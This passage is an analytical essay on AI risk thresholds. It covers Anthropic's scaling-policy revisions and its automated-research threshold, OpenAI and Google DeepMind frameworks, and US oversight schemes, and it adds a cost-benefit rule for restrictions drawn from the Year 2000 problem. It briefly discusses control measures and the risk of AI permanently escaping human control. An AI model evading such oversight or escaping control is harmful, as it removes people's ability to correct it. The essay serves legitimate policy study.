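Williams and Freund found this mostly convincing, though their first reaction had been negative. They pointed out that the promise to pause had never been absolute. A 2023 footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The second version broadened this to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They thought it was better to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise the company would probably not honour.

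They also described a bad incentive in the old policy. Crossing a high threshold could have forced an expensive pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one. Reports might be more honest if admitting it had milder consequences.

But Williams and Freund still thought that dropping the pause made the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report, but it sets the goals and judges its own progress. It must get an outside review of a risk report if a model crosses the automated research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, can also require an outside review, which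 need not be public.

The rewrite also removed the policy's references to hacking, which Anthropic had been assessing but had never set a formal threshold for. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic might no longer expect hacking to cause a catastrophe. Six weeks later, the company announced that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release.

### The threshold for automated research

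The automated research threshold has changed more often than any other. It is meant as a warning that AI systems are speeding up their own development, which could quickly bring all the other dangers closer.

| Version | What counts as crossing |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: AI can do all the work of a junior researcher, or can dramatically speed up progress |
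| February 2026 | AI can fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | AI's overall abilities, not researchers' output, improve twice as fast |
| July 2026 | As above, but only if progress seems likely to speed up further |

In the current policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and a threefold gain in efficiency, which together equal a ninefold increase in compute. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase. Anthropic must also think it plausible that AI, rather than new staff or more chips, caused much of the increase. The threshold is also met if Anthropic's models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost.

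Outside reviewers have disagreed with Anthropic about how close it was to the threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reported that in August Anthropic still thought it had not met the threshold but was less confident than before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the danger from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

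According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's public findings in November as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had not taken part in the review or seen the private report.

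On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current ones. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Waiting for proof would have been risky, because by the time a speed-up shows in test results, the research behind it has already happened.

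A threshold that depends on a forecast is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. The removed material included forecasts for future models. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but the public can't fully judge whether the evidence supports them.

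Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and better attempts to break its own safeguards. It does not require a pause, except in special cases, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over competitors. Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still opposed stopping development.

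### Did Anthropic loosen thresholds as its models neared them?

Critics can make a good case from the dates. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic excluded technically sophisticated employees from the list of thieves its third level had to stop, and eight days later it activated that level. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the junior researcher threshold, but that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to be confident of that. Two weeks later Anthropic dropped that threshold in version 3 and kept only the higher one. The changes of April and July 2026 settled two ambiguities, both in favour of the reading that is harder to meet.

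Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It argued that a handful of dishonest employees added little to a danger that came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards. In July it said that steady or slowing progress meant there was no runaway acceleration to warn of, even if AI was doing much of the work. These arguments are reasonable, and a company will naturally find faults in a definition when it first has to apply it. But a company that wanted to avoid inconvenient safeguards would make the same changes at the same moments, so the reasons alone can't show whether Anthropic was fixing faults or avoiding safeguards.

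Some evidence points the other way. Williams and Freund found that version 3 did not lower any safeguard already in use. In 2025 the company adopted expensive safeguards without proof that it needed them, and in November 2026 it declared a threshold met before it had observed the doubling. Williams and Freund's argument about incentives would predict the November decision, because by then the declaration no longer threatened to force a pause. But this is only one case, and the company had already weakened what the threshold required.

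### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open entirely new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development as well.

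OpenAI's top level for AI self-improvement is much higher than Anthropic's. One way to reach it is for AI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's lower level requires AI to help each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would.

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on the web, as High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it did the same with GPT-5.3-Codex for hacking.

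In the spring of 2026, OpenAI had a formal threshold for hacking and Anthropic did not, yet Anthropic was the more cautious of the two. It kept its best hacking model from the public, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was nearly as capable, with safeguards.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels" and sets an earlier alert for each. The alert gives the company time to test a model more thoroughly and prepare safeguards before the model reaches the critical level. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the alert for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. That November, the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had set off the alert for hacking without reaching the critical level. For AI that speeds up AI research, the framework refers to progress substantially above historical rates but gives no figure.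 Outsiders would therefore find it even harder to tell whether the company had crossed this threshold than whether Anthropic had crossed its own, which is a doubling.

In their 2025 revisions, Google DeepMind added a threshold for AI that manipulates people's beliefs on a large scale, while OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and left it to its ordinary usage rules. Under both frameworks, the company can also take competitors' actions into account. Google DeepMind says that its adoption of the measures in its framework may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

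### Government access and outside auditors in the United States

The executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which companies give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare. The Information reported in November that officials would not explain how the scheme worked (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell what test result would lead the government to object.

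On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a broader agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by their boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

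The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Auditors could still make company thresholds more credible if they see the evidence that companies keep from the public. But Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies must hire auditors by 31 December, a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due.

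Anthropic lets outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that would require other companies to do the same, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

### Who can change each rule

| Rule | Who can change it | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | Technical change, such as better algorithms or hardware |
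| California's threshold | State legislature | None, but a state department must advise on it every year from 2027 |
| New York's threshold | State legislature | None |
| US chip limits | Commerce Department | Its own judgement of national security |
| Anthropic's policy | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | None, but it must publish the changes |
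| OpenAI's framework | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | None fixed |
| Google DeepMind's framework | The company, which reviews it at least once a year | None fixed |
| US pre-release access | The President | None |
| White House accord | The White House and the companies | None |

Everyone listed in the middle column can loosen a rule as well as tighten it. State laws are the slowest to change and could leave an outdated threshold in force for years, while a company can revise its policy in weeks. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026. Its board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust on changes, but the policy does not give the trust a veto.

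A few rules make it slightly harder for companies to loosen their commitments. Anthropic says it will try not to lower a safety goal merely because it has failed to reach it. OpenAI's framework sets stricter conditions for one situation. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own, but it must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly announce the reduction, and judge that the reduction will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep stronger protection than the competitor has.

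## Setting and revising a threshold when errors run both ways

Anyone who sets a threshold for a dangerous technology will sometimes set it too low, which restricts harmless products, or too high, which lets dangerous ones through. People who argue about which mistake is more common usually cite famous cases, which are too few and too far from a random sample to settle the question. A regulator can still make a sensible decision by comparing the harm a restriction would do with the harm it would probably prevent.

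### What six cases can show

Suppose someone scores six well-known warnings about computing and finds that one came true. To estimate how often such warnings are right, they might start with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. If *k* of *n* warnings came true, the average estimate is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For one in six, that is 2/8, or 25 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 58 per cent. The record is therefore consistent with such warnings being right almost never or more than half the time.

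Scoring a single case differently changes the result a lot. The deepfake warnings look like a false alarm if the scorer considers elections, but not if the scorer considers sexual abuse. Counting them as a second real danger raises the estimate to 37.5 per cent and changes the interval to 10 to 71 per cent. The score for the FBI's warning about wiretaps likewise depends on how many years the scorer allows for it to come true.

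Famous cases are also a biased sample. People still tell the story of Iraq's PlayStations because it is funny. If one warning in four is right, but people are three times as likely to remember a false alarm as a warning that came true, only one in ten of the warnings they remember will be right. Collecting more remembered cases would not remove this bias. A government could avoid it by recording every serious warning when it arrives, including the ones it ignores, along with any official reassurance.

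### The Year 2000 problem

A warning can also look like a false alarm because people acted on it. In the late 1990s people warned of widespread computer failures on 1 January 2000, because many older programs stored years as two digits and could treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and very little went wrong.

The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem estimated American spending at about $100 billion in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) and judged it necessary. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), created under UN auspices, likewise said the problem would have "significantly disrupted everyday life" if nobody had dealt with it. Both bodies had promoted the repairs, so they were partly judging their own work.

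The economist John Quiggin (2005) thought most of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted. His best evidence in *The Y2K scare* came from places that had done little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. A British campaign group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, but neither country suffered serious failures. Small businesses that had made no repairs also reopened in January with few problems. Quiggin argued that organisations should have repaired their critical systems and fixed the rest if they failed.

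In defense of the spending, Newsday points out that many other countries relied less on computers than the United States did. Quiggin had already answered that computers were everywhere in Italy too, and that countries with older systems should have suffered more. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* makes a better argument, that software makers sent repairs to customers all over the world, which protected people who had not prepared. Those repairs can't explain why programs that a bank or ministry had written for itself kept working. But the argument means that not every country could have copied Italy, because somebody had to write the repairs.

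Fixing things only when they fail also depends on someone noticing the failure. From 4 January to 24 May 2000, a computer used by nine English hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women in tests for Down's syndrome. More than 150 women received wrong results, according to the Gulf Times. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports that when the results looked odd, the hospital assumed it was seeing a different mixture of women. A routine audit finally found the mistake.

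The evidence supports repairing critical systems much more strongly than checking the chips inside lifts and fax machines. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of such chips to fail, but after tests in the last months of 1999 the estimate fell to 0.001 per cent. The warning about chips was therefore a false alarm, though the one about business software was probably at least partly right.

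Nobody knows how much of the spending on Y2K repairs was worthwhile. Quiggin put the worldwide cost at up to $500 billion and found no serious study of whether the benefits had justified it. A government could have learned a good deal at little expense by leaving a random sample of unimportant systems unrepaired and counting the failures.

### Who gains from being believed

Some suppliers made money from the Year 2000 warnings, but Quiggin thought that fear of blame mattered more. An official who demanded complete repairs risked little blame, because if nothing failed, the repairs would seem to have worked, while one who advised waiting would get little credit for being right and might be sued for being wrong. Sceptics therefore had good reason to keep quiet, which made the agreement among officials weaker evidence than it appeared.

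AI companies have more obvious interests. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could help whichever company is ahead. Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that people had accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking rules that favour it.

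People who reassure the public have interests too. Intel's chairman stood to gain from computer sales when he asked for a higher export limit in 1999, but he was right that the old limit was out of date. A speaker's interest is a good reason to ask for evidence that outsiders can check, but it does not show that the speaker is wrong.

### A rule for when to restrict

Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, compared the Year 2000 repairs to fire insurance. The comparison is fair, since a premium isn't necessarily wasted if the house doesn't burn down. But a premium can still be too high, and a regulator needs a way to judge whether it is.

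Let *p* be the probability of the harm if nobody restricts the technology, *r* the share of the harm that a restriction would prevent, *H* the size of the harm in money, and *C* the cost of the restriction. On average, the restriction prevents harm worth *p* × *r* × *H*, so it is worthwhile when

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *r* × *H* gives the break-even probability, *C*/(*r* × *H*). Suppose a restriction costs $50 million and the possible harm is $10 billion. If the restriction would prevent a fifth of the harm, the break-even probability is 50 million/(0.2 × 10 billion), or 2.5 per cent. If it would prevent only a twentieth, the figure is 10 per cent.

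A warning can therefore be worth acting on despite a record of false alarms. A regulator who restricts technologies that each have a 2.5 per cent chance of causing the harm will break even, with about 39 false alarms for every real danger. The 25 per cent estimate from one real danger in six warnings is ten times that break-even chance. Even if all six warnings had been false alarms, the same method would give 1/8, or 12.5 per cent.

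That method favours warnings, though, because its starting estimate is that half of them are right. Someone more sceptical might start at 5 per cent, and give that estimate as much weight as if they had already seen 20 warnings, one of them right. After six more warnings, one of which proved to be a real danger, their estimate would be 2/26, or 7.7 per cent. They would support the restriction if it prevented a fifth of the harm, but not if it prevented only a twentieth.

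When controllability is weak, a restriction may not be worth imposing even if the warning behind it is certainly right. In this example, a restriction that costs $50 million and prevents less than 0.5 per cent of the harm is not worthwhile, even if the harm is sure to come. The encryption export rules did little to stop determined foreign users, who could download PGP.

A restriction that only delays access has a low *r* unless people use the delay to reduce later harm. Suppose the harm is equally likely in any month of the next ten years and the restriction holds for seven months, roughly the catch-up time for Claude Mythos. The restriction then prevents 7/120, or about 6 per cent, of the expected harm. If defenders spend those months repairing software, they also reduce the harm in later years, and *r* may be several times higher.

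All four numbers are guesses, and *H* is usually the least reliable. An average harm of $10 billion could mean a 90% chance of $1 billion and a 10% chance of $91 billion. The rare outcome then accounts for about 90% of the average, so two people who agree about the most likely harm may still disagree about the restriction.

The rule still helps identify what people disagree about. In the dispute over computer exports, GAO complained that the government had not studied what rivals would do with fast computers, which concerns *p* and *H*. The Commerce Department mostly replied that nobody could control such computers, which concerns *r*. Each could have accepted the other's point without changing its own.

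### What a false alarm costs later

A false alarm may make people ignore the next warning. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested this with an exercise in which participants saw a forecast of the overnight temperature and advice on whether to salt a town's roads, then decided whether to pay for the salt or risk doing without it. The exercise varied how often the advice was a false alarm. Among 354 participants, false alarms made people moderately less willing to take precautions, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

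People were more likely to trust and follow warnings that included a probability. Another experiment, *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found the same and suggested that this is because a flat recommendation sounds certain, so a false alarm damages trust in it more. Forecasts that gave both a probability and a recommendation kept most of the advantages of each. Explaining how the forecaster had used the probabilities, without stating them, was little help.

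These results probably apply only loosely to danger claims about AI. In the road exercise, people made one decision after another with the same kind of advice, whereas warnings about technology come years apart from different speakers. That could weaken the effect, or the effect could be stronger if the public holds the worst exaggerations against everyone who gives warnings. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) thinks something like this happened after 2023, when sensational warnings on social media made a backlash inevitable.

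The break-even rule can include this cost. Let *K* be the extra harm that follows because people ignore later warnings after a false alarm. The restriction is then worthwhile when

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *K*

In the example with a break-even probability of 2.5 per cent, a *K* of $10 million raises it to 3 per cent, and a *K* of $100 million raises it to 7.1 per cent. Lost credibility matters, but the loss has to be very large before it justifies ignoring a likely danger. Missing a danger also damages credibility, because people stop believing the officials who reassured them.

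A warning that prevents harm can also damage credibility. Newsday says the public came to see the Year 2000 problem as a joke or even a hoax. Officials who expect to succeed should therefore say in advance what evidence would show that their precautions had worked, such as failures in systems that nobody had repaired.

### Waiting for better evidence

Regulators can sometimes wait for better evidence before they decide. The chip tests of late 1999 cut the expected failure rate by a factor of at least 2,000, but by then organisations had already spent much of the money. If someone had run those tests two years earlier, organisations could have avoided a great deal of checking.

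Whether to wait depends on how much the delay would reduce protection. Suppose a $10 billion harm has a 5 per cent chance of occurring, and a perfect test of the danger takes six months. A restriction would last five years and cost $50 million, spread evenly over that time. It would prevent 20 per cent of the harm if it began at once, but only 15 per cent if it began after the test.

| Policy | Average net benefit |
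|---|---|
| Restrict for five years without testing | $50 million |
| Test first, then restrict only if the danger is real | $72.5 million |
| Restrict at once, then lift the restriction if the test finds no danger | $93 million |

Testing before restricting is better than restricting without a test, as long as a restriction imposed after the test would still prevent more than 10.5 per cent of the harm. But restricting at once and revising later is better than either. Its advantage depends on officials lifting the restriction, which they are often slow to do. For example, the American limit on computer exports once stayed the same while processors became roughly five times as fast. Real tests are also often inconclusive.

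### Six ways to build in revision

An expiry date makes supporters of a restriction argue for it again. The Senate's Year 2000 committee closed on the date in its charter, 29 February 2000, which Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* treated as rare for a temporary committee. But the committee expected minor problems throughout the year, and the error in the English hospitals continued for almost three more months. An expiry date works better if the law also requires and funds an evaluation of the restriction before it ends.

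Indexed limits rise automatically with some measure of the market or the technology. American officials came close to this when they tied limits on computer exports to market forecasts, but in 2002 those forecasts proved badly wrong. Even an accurate index tracks sales rather than danger, so it would be safer to use the index to trigger a review of the limit than to let it change the limit automatically.

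Most AI companies' policies already use tests as triggers, but the virology test that AI passed years early was a poor guide to how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. The tests also go out of date. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, in Scientific American, reported that AI systems were changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) calls for public, standardised tests to close the gap, but developers can train models to pass public tests.

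Governments and companies can also publish predictions and set a date for checking them. Before 2000, the consulting firm Gartner estimated that 35 per cent of Year 2000 failures would occur during 1999, because many accounting systems would start using the new dates early. By that estimate, 2000 would bring about twice as many failures as 1999. Quiggin pointed out that no critical systems had reportedly failed in 1999, so the same estimate implied that none would fail in 2000. Some failures must have gone unreported, so his conclusion was a little too confident, but the lack of reported failures should at least have prompted a review. Gartner's prediction was useful because people could check it early, but no one was responsible for acting on the result.

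Incident reports show where harm has occurred only if people send them. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Canada, reported no incidents on the official international website for Year 2000 problems, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, thought many people abroad had been too embarrassed to admit their problems.

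In surveys taken before 1 January 2000, over 70 per cent of companies said they had already had Year 2000 faults, almost none of which the public knew about. Regulators who want to know how often AI systems cause harm should therefore survey companies confidentially as well as wait for reports.

Time-limited access to Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start, but it ended long before software maintainers had repaired most of the flaws. A developer could instead base the decision to widen access partly on how many serious flaws defenders had fixed. That would make the delay more useful but not longer, because competitors would not wait for the repairs.

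### Four positions on AI thresholds

#### Precaution

The case for precaution is strongest when a mistake would leave nobody to correct it. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Amodei wants to slow down, but Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says the driver has to stop the car. Unlike an unnecessary pause, human extinction can't be reversed. If *H* includes extinction, even a small *p* and a small *r* can justify a very burdensome restriction.

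Amodei replies that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI could bring great benefits, including in medicine. A huge *H* also makes the break-even rule hard to use, because it can justify conflicting policies, such as a pause for fear of losing control of AI and a race for fear of a permanent dictatorship with powerful AI. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should delay doing so whatever its competitors do.

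Quiggin argued that precaution in the Year 2000 case should not become an attempt to reduce every risk to zero. He would have concentrated on the critical systems. This is a good argument against restricting every capable model, but a weak one against restricting the few that could do irreversible harm, if anyone can identify them in time.

#### Resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on helping society withstand AI's harms. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available. If so, *r* is small for most restrictions, and a society that relies on them will be unprepared when they fail. Better software repair, disease surveillance and fraud checks would also work against attackers who use no AI, so money spent on them is less likely to be wasted if a forecast proves wrong. For example,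 a bank that confirms large payments by calling a known number does not have to predict which kind of deepfake a thief will use.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect institutions to change more slowly than AI does. That delays some harms, but it is a problem for their proposal because defences depend on institutions too. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is spreading through American critical infrastructure faster than operators can protect against the risks. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing things down can provide valuable time, but they object to treating the status quo as a goal in itself.

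#### If-then commitments

People who disagree about whether AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. Someone who doubts that a model will ever help a novice make a biological weapon should expect a rule for that case to impose very little burden, while people who fear such a model get a promise of protection before it arrives. If-then commitments also avoid putting the full burden of a restriction on every harmless model built in the meantime.

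A related legal approach is to require transparency first and add binding rules when the evidence supports them. Amodei used to favour starting this way, partly because detailed early rules could become "safety theater". Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* found the approach sensible in principle but dangerously slow for someone who expected powerful AI within one or two years. A condition does little good if legislators need three years to act after a model meets it. If-then rules therefore work best when the response is already written into law or a contract, and when the company that would bear the cost is not the only judge of whether the condition has been met.

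#### Mandatory tests and short waits

By November 2026 Amodei wanted binding rules. Besides outside testing, he proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, with a government agency able to lengthen the wait. The wait would apply whether or not a test had found a danger, so it would give testers time to look for one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him saying that federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and that companies would remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had followed the rules.

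Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days as an experiment. Häggström calculated that over six generations of models this would delay progress by at most 84 days, assuming no progress during the waits. The delay would be shorter in practice because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *w* days delays progress by *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

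| New model's effect on research speed | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent faster | 2.3 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 45 days |

Waiting therefore delays research only a little when a new model hardly speeds it up. The delay is greater when the model speeds research up a lot, but that is also when outsiders most need time to examine the model. Two weeks is still very short for a serious examination.

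Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). The company said the delay had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*, 2026). Many of these problems may be trivial, but the number suggests that a company can use a delay well when it controls the systems that need repair.

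Mandatory testing also requires enough qualified testers. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills needed for a strict system such as one proposed in Massachusetts, and that training more may take longer than many expect. A law could therefore require tests that nobody is available to do properly, which would falsely reassure the public.

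### The facts that divide them

People who expect superintelligence soon and people who expect slower change agree on more than their arguments with each other suggest. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) looks for points of agreement and supports measures including transparency from developers, independent audits and preventing AI from improving itself without monitoring.

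Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the worst harms would be reversible. Someone who thinks AI could permanently escape human control has good reason to favour precaution, because revising the threshold later could not undo the loss. If the expected harms are expensive but recoverable, such as more fraud and break-ins, it is easier to accept some mistakes and learn from them. Past cases are little help in settling this, since none involved harm on the scale of a permanent loss of control.

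How long a restriction can hold is easier to measure. If competitors and open-weight models keep catching up within about seven months, a restriction by one company can do little more than give defenders a head start. If catching up took several years, perhaps because the most capable models became too expensive to copy, advocates of resilience would have to take restrictions more seriously. An international agreement could have the same effect if governments could verify it.

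If-then commitments and mandatory tests depend on whether tests can reveal a danger before it causes harm. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones, and they plan to repeat open-ended tests as models improve. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI agents. If tests like these turn out to predict well what AI does in practice, a regulator can wait for a result before restricting a model. Otherwise, the regulator has to choose between restricting models that may be harmless and relying on defences.

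The value of a short delay depends on what people do with it. Delay helped Anthropic's security work more than it helped open-source repairs, which were slow largely because the volunteers, unlike Anthropic, had no staff to reassign. Governments could speed up these repairs by paying for them, and could then measure how much harm each month of delay prevented.
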